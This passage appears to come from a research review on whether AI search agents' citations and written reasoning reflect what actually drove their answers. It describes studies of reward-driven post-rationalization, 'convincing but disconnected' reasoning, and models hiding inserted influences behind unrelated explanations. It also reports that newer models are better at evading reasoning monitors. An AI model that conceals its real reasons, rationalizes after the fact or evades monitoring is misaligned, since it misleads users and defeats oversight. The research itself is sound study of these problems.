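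$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Here $L$ is that preference in each run. The score is 0 if copying activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one has no effect, and 1 if it restores the full tendency to cite.

The activations at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, even though the question was the same in both runs. Those activations seem to reflect that the document had mentioned the same country. The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive, though they might be expected to be if the model cited the document because it took the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites a document may depend on a rough match between names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

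A second experiment supports this separation. Parts of the network involved in citing were strengthened by 20 per cent, and the model then added more than 90 per cent of the citations it had previously missed, with hardly any change in its answers. The evidence for name matching is weaker, because the relevant sentence named the country in the question and contained the answer, while the irrelevant one did neither. Testing a sentence that named the country but didn't contain the answer, such as one about Uganda's coffee exports, would help to show which of the two mattered. The main analysis also covers only one small model and questions that ask for a single fact.

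Other researchers use the inside of the model to produce the citations themselves. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called MIRAGE, which starts from a finished answer. For each word $i$, it compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the documents present and with them absent:

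$$m_i = \text{KL}\left(P^i_{\text{with}} \parallel P^i_{\text{without}}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If $m_i$ is small, the model would probably have written the word without the documents, and MIRAGE gives it no citation. If $m_i$ is large, MIRAGE finds the document words that most influenced that word's probability and cites the documents that contain them.

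In one example, a model wrote that people can prevent false alarms by entering a code on a keypad, and cited a document. According to the document, a code can stop an alarm that has already gone off. An automated check for source support accepted the citation, but MIRAGE found no document that had much influence on the sentence. The combined score for citation precision and recall was 30.6 for the citations that Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote itself, and 45.6 for those from MIRAGE. With Llama 2, MIRAGE raised the score only from 26.0 to 27.6.

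These scores measure whether the cited documents support the answer, so they are weak evidence that MIRAGE finds the true causes. If a model relies on the wrong document, a faithful citation method should cite that document and score lower for it. A better argument for MIRAGE is that it measures the documents' influence directly, though Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how one calculates influence.

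A more recent method derives citations from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on particular earlier words as it writes the next one. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, describes finding the single attention component that best tracks supporting sentences and recording where it points while the model writes. LongCite-8B, a model trained to cite, scored 72.0 for the citations it wrote and 86.4 for those derived from its attention.

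The researchers chose that attention component because it points to sentences similar in meaning to what the model is writing, and GPT-4o then judged whether the cited sentences supported the claims. A high score could therefore mean only that the component is good at finding matching text. Showing that these sentences produced the answer would require removing them and checking whether the answer changed, and the main experiments do not include this test. The manuscript also warrants some caution because its limitations section describes a different project, about merging fine-tuned models.

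Both methods need access to the model's internals, and they cover only the writing step. If one agent writes the report from another's notes, the writing agent's activations can at most show which note it used, not that a passage from a much earlier search led the system to the page the note came from.

### Deleting a document and replaying the run

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked for causes across the whole search. They ran the Qwen agent from the Lingle example on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, most of which require several pieces of information. For each passage the agent had read, they restored the run to that point, deleted the passage, and let the agent continue. They then compared each new run with the original in three ways.

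$\Delta_{\text{answer}}$ is how much the final answer's quality fell, with quality measured from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct answer. $\Delta_{\text{query}}$ is how much the next search's quality fell, with quality measured from 0 to 1 by how highly the results rank the passages needed for the question. $\Delta_{\text{turns}}$ is the number of extra turns the agent took. A positive value of any of the three means the passage helped.

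The three measures have different ranges, so the researchers rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values they observed. These were −1 and 1 for the first two, and −2 and 3 for turns. The total, which they call counterfactual trajectory utility (CTU), is

$$\text{CTU} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{answer}} + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_{\text{query}} + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_{\text{turns}} + 2}{5}$$

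If deleting a passage changes nothing, all three differences are 0 and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. A score above 1.4 means the passage helped on balance, and a score below 1.4 means the agent did better without it.

The paper does not give a score for the passage that named Lingle, but invented values show how the calculation works. Suppose that without this passage the agent gives a wrong answer, so that answer quality falls from 1 to 0. Its next search scores 0.3 instead of 0.8, and it takes one extra turn. The differences are 1, 0.5 and 1, and the score is

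$$\frac{1 + 1}{2} + \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} + \frac{1 + 2}{5} = 1.0 + 0.75 + 0.6 = 2.35$$

The passage would then have been very useful. If the agent had already known Lingle's name, or had found it in another passage from the same search, deleting this passage might have changed nothing, and the passage would have scored 1.4.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared this score with each passage's usefulness on its own. They gave a language model the question, with and without the passage, and measured whether the passage improved its answer. Over 23,322 observations, the correlation between the two measures was −0.026, so one told them almost nothing about the other. The percentages were:

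| | Deleting it hurt the run | Deleting it did not hurt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on its own | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Not useful on its own | 35.7 | 61.0 |

They call the 35.7 per cent "bridge" documents and think these documents steer the search towards other material. But the group is broader than that, because it includes every passage whose deletion made the total score worse, even if only because the agent needed one extra turn.

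A separate result is more consistent with steering. Names that occurred mainly in the passages needed for a question appeared in the agent's next query 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for names that occurred only in irrelevant passages. This correlation does not establish steering, because names closely related to the question are likely to appear in a query anyway. Names in bridge documents were also no more likely than other names to appear in the next query.

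### How much of the effect is noise

The figure of 35.7 per cent is less informative than it looks. Of the passages, 96.7 per cent were not useful on their own, and 36.85 per cent had a score above 1.4. If the two properties were independent, 0.967 × 0.3685, or 35.6 per cent, would fall into the bridge group. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out and put more weight on a version that replaces usefulness on its own with the scores of two search-ranking methods. In that version the bridge group is 27.2 per cent and the same calculation gives 27.1 per cent, so that figure also adds nothing to the finding that the measures are unrelated.

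They might appear unrelated because the replays are noisy. An agent can take a different path after a trivial change to its input, such as the removal of a useless passage. The researchers reduced this noise by making the model always choose its most probable next word and by running everything on identical hardware. They acknowledge that some randomness remains and expect it to matter little over so many observations, but they do not measure it.

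Averaging many observations makes a mean more reliable, but it doesn't correct a count of scores above a threshold. Suppose none of the passages mattered and small accidents changed the result in half of the replays, with improvement and worsening equally likely. About a quarter of the passages would then score above 1.4 and appear useful. Such noise also pushes a correlation towards zero.

The published figures suggest that this is a real concern. The standard deviation of $\Delta_{\text{answer}}$ is 0.41 and its mean is −0.02. Because no single change can exceed 1, at least 17 per cent of the deletions must have changed the quality of the answer, and the improvements slightly outweighed the losses. Across all three measures, the mean score was 1.391, just below the score that indicates no effect. The agent may have done better without some passages because they misled it, but a model that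 often changes its answer for no good reason would produce much the same pattern. Replacing an irrelevant passage with another irrelevant one and replaying the run would show how much of the variation is noise.

Deleting one passage at a time can also miss causes. If two passages give Lingle's name, the agent can use either, so deleting one may have no effect. Both would then score 1.4, although the agent needed one of them. The problem is probably worse on the web, where many pages repeat the same fact. Deleting every passage that contains the fact would help, but someone would first have to find them all.

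Finally, the agent used a small, older model and was limited to far fewer searches than the agents tested on BrowseComp-Plus made. In a longer search, an early passage can affect more of the later steps, but the agent also has more chances to recover after losing it. The experiment also did not test citations. The agent listed the documents it relied on, but the researchers did not report whether those documents scored higher than the ones it left out.

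### When a supporting source might be enough

Many readers may wonder why it matters where a claim came from if the cited source supports it. The claim is no less true if the model remembered it from training, and the reader can still check the evidence. People also reach conclusions first and find reasons later. A lawyer may have a hunch about a case before looking for precedents, and readers don't treat the references in a scientific paper as a record of how its writers came to believe each sentence.

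If an agent learns a fact from one reliable page and cites another that contains the same fact, no reader is worse off. This is a strong objection to treating every unfaithful citation as a failure. The objection is weaker when readers can't check all the evidence and take the existence of a supporting source as a sign that the claim is right, because the strength of that sign depends on how the agent found the source.

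Suppose that 80 per cent of web pages on a topic support a claim if it is true, and 20 per cent if it is false, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. One agent opens a single page and reports what it finds. If that page supports the claim, the claim is 80 per cent likely to be true. Another agent already believes the claim and reads up to ten pages until one agrees. If the pages are independent, it will find a supporting page for a false claim with probability

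$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

and for a true claim almost always. Its citation therefore raises the likelihood that the claim is true only from 50 to about 53 per cent. Both agents could cite the same page for the same sentence, and an audit of source support would give them the same mark. This is the one-sidedness of the bottled-water reports again, at the level of a single claim.

A record of every page the second agent opened would expose its method, without any test of what caused the answer. A record of everything a lawyer read would likewise expose one who mentions only the favourable precedents, but in that case the other side's lawyer will usually look for the rest.

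Wallat and colleagues propose that, to avoid misplaced trust, a model should omit the citation or cite "model memory" when it has answered from memory. Readers would then know where a claim came from but would lose a source they could check. An agent could avoid this loss by saying that it recalled the claim and then found a supporting page. The harm done by the present practice is uncertain because Wallat and colleagues did not test how unfaithful citations affect users, which they say needs a separate study.

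An agent might also recall a dose, check it on a medicines regulator's website, and be ready to correct itself if the website gave a different figure. Deleting the page would leave the answer unchanged, so a test like that of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues would find that the page had no effect. Changing the dose on the page would change the answer. This second test is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent, because it shows whether the agent would have reported a figure that contradicted its memory. The test is a version of the requirement that Wallat and colleagues left for future work.

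## Whether each step of the reasoning fits the searches and the evidence

Anyone who has the trajectory can check whether its steps fit together without rerunning the agent. For example, if an agent writes that it needs a governor's party and then searches for her date of birth, a reader can see the mismatch. Zhou and colleagues defined three such checks for search agents. They call the property "faithfulness", but "step agreement" is a safer name because steps can agree with one another without having produced the answer.

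### Three checks on a trajectory

The query check tests whether a search query follows from the reasoning just before it. The evidence check tests whether the reasoning after a search uses its results. The answer check tests whether the final answer follows from the reasoning.

The search for a musician with a "euphoric finale", from Chen and colleagues' paper on retrieval, contains a good example of agreement. The agent eventually settled on the Swedish artist Otto Knows. It checked him against each clue, noted that the Wikipedia snippet did not mention his childhood, and decided to search for that. This reasoning passes the evidence check. A query about his childhood would then pass the query check, and the answer "Otto Knows" would pass the answer check.

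Zhou and colleagues describe two failures by Search-R1, a small open search agent. In one, the agent was asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The search returned a biography of the banker Walter Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that the results had no information about her husband. This failed the evidence check because the biography names him, though the agent was right that the results did not give his title. It then said it would try a different approach, but sent exactly the same query again and answered "partner", which was her son's position.

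In the other run, the agent had to name a genre associated with Wim Schuhmacher. It described him as a filmmaker and then searched for "It is Real Time Part. It is the same for the other genre?" Its last reasoning settled on "parapsychology" and something called "Real Time Part", and it answered "reality television", which fails the answer check. The researchers cite both runs as examples of queries that follow from the reasoning. The first query in each run does, but the "Real Time Part" query and the repeated search for Goldman's husband do not.

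### Similar accuracy, very different reasoning

The team applied the checks to released versions of three agents: Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA. All of them learned by reinforcement learning, mainly from rewards for correct final answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the queries and the use of evidence. For the answer check, a program looked for the words of the answer in the last piece of reasoning. These are the results on HotpotQA, in per cent:

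| Agent (7 billion parameters) | Correct answers | Query check | Evidence check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

Accuracy varied by only three points, so it is almost useless for judging step agreement. Most of the agents did worst on the evidence check. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that all the agents did well on the query check, but their figures for DeSA contradict this.

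The second version of Search-R1 also earned a reward for formatting its output correctly. After a search, it often ignored the documents, restated what it needed to find and searched again, until it ran out of searches and had to answer. This did not lower its accuracy. Presumably it took its answers from the documents or from parametric memory without writing down how it reached them.

The checks are looser than their definitions. Reasoning is supposed to pass the evidence check if it is a valid summary of the new results or a valid deduction from them, but the judge is told to check only whether it "considers" them. The reasoning about Louisa Goldman does discuss the results, so a lenient judge might pass it. The answer check is a word search, so it would pass reasoning that mentions an answer only to reject it, and fail reasoning that expresses the answer in other words. When a second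 model judged whether the reasoning implied the answer, Search-R1's score on HotpotQA fell from 77.4 to 46.1 per cent. The researchers preferred the word search because that model often rejected coherent reasoning when the answer was very short.

### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a question many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned the most reward. If only the answer counts, the reward for a run is

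$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two runs on the Hawaii question end with the answer "Republican". In one, the agent reads Linda Lingle's name in the search results and then searches for her party. In the other, it writes that the results are useless and answers from memory. Both runs earn a reward of 1, so training encourages the reasoning in both.

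Reasoning that helps the agent find answers does earn more reward on average. A muddled plan can produce a bad query, so the agent has some incentive to plan its searches well. But once the results arrive, the model can read them directly while writing its answer, and gains nothing by explaining how it used them. This may be why Search-R1 and ReSearch did better on the query check than on the evidence check. *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a 2026 paper on science questions, similarly conjectures that guessing an answer and then verifying it is always better than giving up under such a reward, because the reward is the same whether a correct answer was guessed or derived.

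Zhou and colleagues did not test the agents before training, so their scores cannot show whether the reward made the reasoning worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) made that comparison for citations in medical answers. They first trained a model on examples from a stronger one, then continued training with rewards for correct answers only. Accuracy rose from 69.6 to 74.6 per cent, but the share of claims whose citation was missing or did not support them rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent.

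The researchers attribute the rise to post-rationalization. The results fit that account but do not establish it, because an agent that reads its sources carelessly would also make more unsupported claims. The starting point was also unusually favourable, since the researchers had kept only examples with well-supported claims. Part of the increase may therefore come from the model losing a newly learned habit of supporting its claims.

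### Adding the checks to the reward

Zhou and colleagues then trained their own version of Search-R1 with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

They left out the query check because they considered the scores high enough already and wanted to save computation. The small weights keep the emphasis on correct answers, and accuracy fell when they raised either weight above 0.05.

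The team trained a smaller model to judge the evidence check, because calling a large commercial model for every step would have been too slow and expensive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples, and the team used most of them for training. On 100 further examples, the smaller judge agreed with one of the researchers 91 per cent of the time.

The table gives averages over seven sets of questions, in per cent:

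| Reward | Correct answers | Query check | Evidence check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1 | 84.6 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Plus evidence check | 44.7 | 84.2 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Plus answer check | 43.9 | 86.0 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| Plus both | 44.5 | 85.6 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

The paper reports relative gains of about 14 per cent on the evidence check and 7.7 per cent on the answer check, or about 9 and 6 percentage points. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that need several facts, the evidence score rose only from 34.9 to 35.4 per cent with the evidence reward.

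The smaller judge supplied the evidence reward during training and also graded the evidence check afterwards, so an agent that had only learned to score well with this judge would show the same improvement. The researchers say they avoided this circularity by using a different judge, but that applies to their tests of the existing agents, not to these results. The agent trained with the evidence reward also improved on the answer check, which is more convincing because it was not rewarded for passing that check.

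Accuracy also does not depend on the judge. The gain of 1.6 points is small but probably real, because three training runs with the evidence reward averaged between 44.2 and 44.6 per cent, all above the original agent. The team did not repeat the original agent's training, so it is unknown how much that agent's accuracy would vary between runs.

The team rewarded only correct answers for the first pass through the training data, then phased in the new rewards over another half a pass. The version that used the evidence reward from the start had the best step agreement, with an evidence score of 76.6 per cent instead of 69.7, but its accuracy was 43.3 per cent instead of 44.7. They think the agent had learned to maximise the evidence reward before it had tried enough ways of searching.

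### Rewards for useful searches

Much of the 2026 work on step-level rewards aims instead to help agents find answers. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a step earns a reward when it finds a new piece of evidence that the question is known to require. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a way to estimate how useful each retrieved fact is by comparing a group of runs on the same question. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) lists other methods, including one that scores each query for novelty and usefulness. An agent can earn all these rewards with productive searches, even if its written reasoning does not match those searches.

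Some methods grade the reasoning. *FaithMed* (2026) uses a judge to score how well a medical agent asks its question and how well it gathers, appraises and applies evidence. The judge also compares steps the agent took in similar situations.

Designers also have to decide how to reward a correct answer with bad reasoning. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, the agent still earns most of the reward. *Search-R2* (2026) describes a bonus for useful searches that the agent gets only if its answer is correct, so it gains nothing from searching well without solving the task. Under both rules, a lucky guess still earns credit. Chen, Zhang and Cai give no credit for a correct answer if any claim in the agent's evidence summary lacks support from its own citations. With this rule and some smaller rewards, unsupported claims fell to 4.7 per cent and accuracy stayed at 75.1 per cent. The training reward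 and the final test both measured whether citations support their claims, though with different judges, so a large improvement on that test should be expected.

### What a search engine can learn from the reasoning

To separate the value of an agent's reasoning from the value of training their search model, AgentIR, Chen and colleagues varied whether the model saw the reasoning and whether they had trained it on searches by research agents. The figures are percentages of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus:

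| Agent | Untrained, query only | Untrained, with reasoning | Trained, query only | Trained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 48.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 66.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47.6 | 51.3 | 59.2 | 67.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 |

With the trained search model, the reasoning added 7 to 8 points for every agent. Tongyi-DeepResearch also found 78.9 per cent of the relevant documents instead of 70.0 per cent, and needed about two fewer searches per question. The untrained model gained almost nothing from GLM-4.7's reasoning, so a search model may need training to use this text.

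To test whether any extra context would help, the researchers also trained search models that saw the user's original question or all the agent's earlier queries. Both improved Tongyi-DeepResearch's result, but only to about 63 per cent. Adding all its earlier reasoning did no better. Earlier reasoning contains abandoned guesses, such as Finland for the musician's country, while the latest reasoning tends to repeat what the agent has confirmed and drop the rest.

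This is good evidence that the text reflects the state of the search. It is weaker evidence about cause, because the researchers passed the reasoning to the search model themselves. With an ordinary search engine, only the query affects the results. The agent's query about a backroom studio left out most of its reasoning but would probably still pass the query check. The experiment also did not test whether the final answer depended on the reasoning.

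### Consistent steps that decide nothing

An agent that can name Linda Lingle's party without searching can pass all three checks by searching anyway and writing that the results identify her as a Republican. Rewards for step agreement might encourage this, because a judge that sees only the text can't tell whether the agent relied on the summary it wrote.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which models rewarded for each reasoning step learned to write "convincing but disconnected" reasoning. According to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), rewarding models only for correct answers does not ensure that outsiders can verify their reasoning or that the reasoning affects the answer.

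Accuracy rose along with step agreement, which Zhou and colleagues could cite as evidence that the new reasoning was not only for show. But the rewards may also have changed how the agent searched, and the team did not test whether altering the reasoning changed the answers. The checks are easier to defend as a way to find faults. If an agent writes that the results don't mention Louisa Goldman's husband when they name him, its account is wrong at that point, whatever caused the answer. Passing the checks is much weaker evidence that an account is right.

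Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, go further and reward an agent when search results influence its next step. After a run, they take the reasoning and query the agent wrote next, $a_{t+1}$, and calculate how likely the model was to write those same words with the latest results $E_t$ visible and with them masked:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{m}\left[\log P(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, E_t) - \log P(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, \text{masked } E_t)\right]$$

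Here $h_t$ is everything before those results and $m$ is the number of tokens in the next step. A score of 0 means the results did not change how likely the step was. A score of 0.69 means they made each token about twice as likely on average, since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

This reward also lets an agent raise its score by responding to anything in the results, relevant or not. With this reward alone, 28.9 per cent of runs relied on irrelevant evidence, compared with 11.3 per cent for an agent rewarded only for correct answers. Combining the two rewards lowered that share to 9.1 per cent. It also raised the share of runs that used supporting evidence to 60.7 per cent, from 21.9 per cent with the answer reward alone.

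Guo and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to classify runs by whether the evidence had shaped the answer or only confirmed the agent's existing answer. Among runs with correct answers, it classified 70.2 per cent as shaped by the evidence, compared with 59.4 per cent for an agent whose step rewards measured progress towards the right answer. GPT-5.5, too, had access only to the text. The masking test is more direct, but it covers only the agent's next reasoning and query. An agent could use every result to guide its next search and still write its final answer from memory.

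## Whether the written reasoning drives the answer, and whether models say so

A reasoning trace can be coherent and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for an effect by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Some then ask the model why it gave its answer and check whether the explanation mentions something they know influenced it. These tests measure different things, since reasoning can determine an answer even if the model later gives a different reason, and a model can openly mention an influence in reasoning it didn't need to reach its answer.

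Most of these experiments use short questions and no searching, so they are better evidence about language models in general than about research agents.

### Changing one step

The usual test starts with a question the model answers correctly. The researcher splits the model's reasoning into steps, replaces one with a false step, deletes everything after it, and makes the model continue from there. If the answer changes, the step probably mattered. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used the same logic in their replays, but deleted a document the agent had read instead of changing a reasoning step.

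Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this test more than 21,000 times on Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model. They might change a 2 to a 7 in a calculation, or insert a confident claim that a wrong option is the right one. The model could then ignore the false step, notice and correct it (by remarking, for example, that the problem says 3 and not 7), or follow it to a wrong answer. All figures are percentages:

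| Questions | Normal accuracy | Ignored the false step | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

In school maths, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer whatever the altered step contained. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning matters more when a model finds the question harder. That fits the argument from computation theory that only hard problems require written steps. It is also a problem for anyone hoping to catch mistakes by reading traces. The trace may not affect the answer on easy questions, and on hard ones the model may already have followed a bad step by the time someone notices it.

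The distinction between ignoring a step and correcting it is unreliable. Among the runs that recovered, a language model classed anywhere from 4 to 89 per cent as ignoring the step, depending on its instructions. The last column is much more reliable, because two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 examples they checked.

Jia and Mu attribute almost all the variation they could explain to difficulty and hardly any to the kind of edit, but in their figures the kind of edit seems to matter too. On the multistep arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of runs. Verbal edits did so in only about 19 to 24 per cent of runs on that task and two similar ones. Evidently, a wrong number that the model has to calculate with causes more errors than a false remark about the result.

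### Project Ariadne and the global-warming answer

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, expresses this kind of test in the notation of causal models. The reasoning consists of steps $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, and the intervention

$$do(s_k = s'_k)$$

forces step $k$ to be a version that contradicts the original. The model writes the later steps again and gives a new answer $a^*$, which the test compares with the original answer $a$:

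$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

$S$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the answers are in meaning, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigns here. If $\phi$ is close to 0, the edit made almost no difference. Khanzadeh counts a violation of faithfulness if $S$ is above a set threshold and the edit was strong enough that the answer should have changed.

Khanzadeh had a system built on GPT-4o answer a question about global warming, then answer it again starting instead from a premise denying that humans cause climate change. The two answers were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9698, so $\phi$ was about 0.03. Khanzadeh concludes that the model already had its answer in parametric memory and used the reasoning to justify it.

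The test found violations in 92 per cent of general-knowledge questions, 96 per cent of science questions and 20 per cent of maths questions. These percentages are hard to rely on because the paper describes both a set of 500 questions and an audit of 30 traces, and 30 traces could not have produced all three rates. A rate of 96 per cent requires at least 23 traces, 92 per cent at least 12, and 20 per cent at least 5, for a total of at least 40. Reasoning plausibly matters more for calculations than for well-known facts. But Jia and Mu found that edits had less effect on easy maths than on any other questions they tried, so this contrast may depend on how hard the calculations are.

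Khanzadeh's interpretation is also open to dispute. He reports that the model often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to the accepted view, which he calls "catastrophic for *faithfulness*". But someone who found a false premise in their notes, crossed it out and wrote down why would also reach their original conclusion, and the correction would be part of their reasoning. The score $\phi$ does not distinguish such a correction from reasoning that the model never used.

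### RFEval's two conditions

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and lets the model continue. It then checks whether the text is consistent, as well as whether the argument changed the output.

Their first condition is a consistent stance. The reasoning, any explanation and the answer must favour the same conclusion, unless the model identifies what was wrong with the earlier part. The second condition is causal influence, which means that the inserted argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning, the answer, or both. They call the reasoning faithful if

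$$\chi(o) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(o, o') = 1$$

where $o$ is the original output, $o'$ is the output after the insertion, $\chi$ is 1 for a consistent stance, and $\kappa$ is 1 for causal influence. They count only cases in which the inserted argument contradicts the model's original conclusion, because otherwise an unchanged answer would mean nothing.

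Suppose a model normally answers "Republican" to the Hawaii question, and someone inserts an argument that the governor must have been a Democrat because the state usually elects Democrats. The conditions give these results:

| What the model does next | Consistent stance | Causal influence | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers "Democrat" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the mistake and answers "Republican" | Yes | No | No |
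| Returns to "Republican" without saying why | No | No | No |
| Argues for "Democrat" but answers "Republican" | No | Yes | No |

Han and colleagues illustrate their test with a case that matches the third row. The model's original output was consistent, but after the insertion its answer stayed the same and no longer followed from what came before, so the model failed both conditions.

The second row shows a problem with the measure. A model that finds the flaw, explains it and keeps its correct answer has used its reasoning as a reader would want, but the formula classes it as unfaithful. Of the four models in the table, only the one that accepted the bad argument counts as faithful. A low score may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to resist errors.

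Han and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on 7,186 problems and found 49.7 per cent of the outputs they evaluated unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1 per cent for Magistral-Small to 73.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Across tasks, it was lowest on programming (24.2 per cent) and highest on legal questions (70.2 per cent). It averaged 51.7 per cent on questions about a supplied passage from medical research, the task closest to an agent's work.

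Most failures involved an inconsistent stance after the insertion. This is more worrying than an unchanged answer, because a reader would find an argument for one conclusion followed, without explanation, by a different one.

Fewer outputs from two models passed when reinforcement learning followed training on worked examples. The share fell from 60.1 to 46.3 per cent for MiMo-7B and from 61.4 to 50.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suspect that rewards based mainly on the answer and its format caused the drop. Some of it could instead come from models getting better at recovering from false steps, because under RFEval's definition a model that recovers and keeps its answer cannot pass. Jia and Mu found that a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed false steps much less often.

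### Leaving out Einstein

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models report an influence, in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which models almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. At the start of the model's reasoning, they then inserted a reason to leave that item out. For Einstein, the extreme reason was that he was human and the model hated humans, and the plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

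Three open-weight models answered each request 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each version. This produced 15,000 ordinary answers and 30,000 altered ones, or 45,000 in all. Without an insertion, all three models included the expected item more than 99 per cent of the time. With one, the percentages were:

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
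|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted text clearly altered the answers. When asked about the omission, the models usually gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields or thinking that Einstein overshadowed everyone else. The paper reports that models concealed the influence more than 90 per cent of the time, out of 30,000 follow-up questions, but this applies only to the half with extreme reasons. With plausible reasons, they disclosed the influence about 40 per cent of the time on average.

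Even that figure may be too low. The paper describes the follow-up question as being for answers that had dropped the item, but the total of 30,000 includes answers that kept it. If the answers that kept it were counted as failures to disclose, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible reason in about 63 per cent of the answers that had changed (35.3 out of 56.4), rather than 35.3 per cent. The same correction hardly affects the results for extreme reasons, where disclosure would still average only about 9 per cent.

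The true explanation is also uncertain. Each insertion contained a decision to leave Einstein out and a reason for it, and the model may have followed the decision and ignored the reason. A reply counted as disclosure only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, so "I had decided not to include him" would not have counted even if accurate. Inserting the decision without a reason would show how much the reason contributed.

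### A real cause and a false explanation

These results may seem contradictory, since the reasoning determined the answer and yet the model could not, or would not, say so. But the model writes the list and the explanation separately:

$$a = f(q, r), \qquad e = g(q, r, a, w)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $r$ the reasoning, $a$ the list, $w$ the question about the omission, and $e$ the explanation. The words about avoiding Einstein can be the part of $r$ that changes $a$, while $e$ depends mostly on $q$ and $a$. The model's training data included many discussions of famous scientists, which it can use to write a sensible defence of almost any list. Nothing in the process requires it to check which part of $r$ changed $a$.

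In at least some cases the model could still read the inserted text. One reply that counted as disclosure described an "emotionally charged instruction" in the model's private reasoning. The models also disclosed plausible reasons far more often than hateful ones, which suggests that they sometimes left a reason out to avoid repeating offensive text. Hao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's activations while it wrote these explanations resembled a pattern associated with flattering or pleasing the user. The strongest correlation they report across the 50 requests is 0.56. Because this is a maximum, it is weak evidence about the typical explanation, and it does not establish that the model meant to deceive anyone.

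A user who asks a research agent why it ignored a particular trial is in much the same position as Hao and colleagues. The agent's reply is another piece of writing, and it can be wrong even if the original reasoning gave the real reason.

Earlier experiments put a hint in the prompt and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A), but gave other reasons for the choice. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead cut reasoning short or altered it, and found that models sometimes still gave the same answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the hint test to models trained to reason at length. The rate at which these models acknowledged relying on a hint was often below 20 per cent, as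 Jia and Mu also note. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in 2025 that reasoning may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful" in this sense.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company as finding that the next version is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

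### When an edit gives the wrong impression

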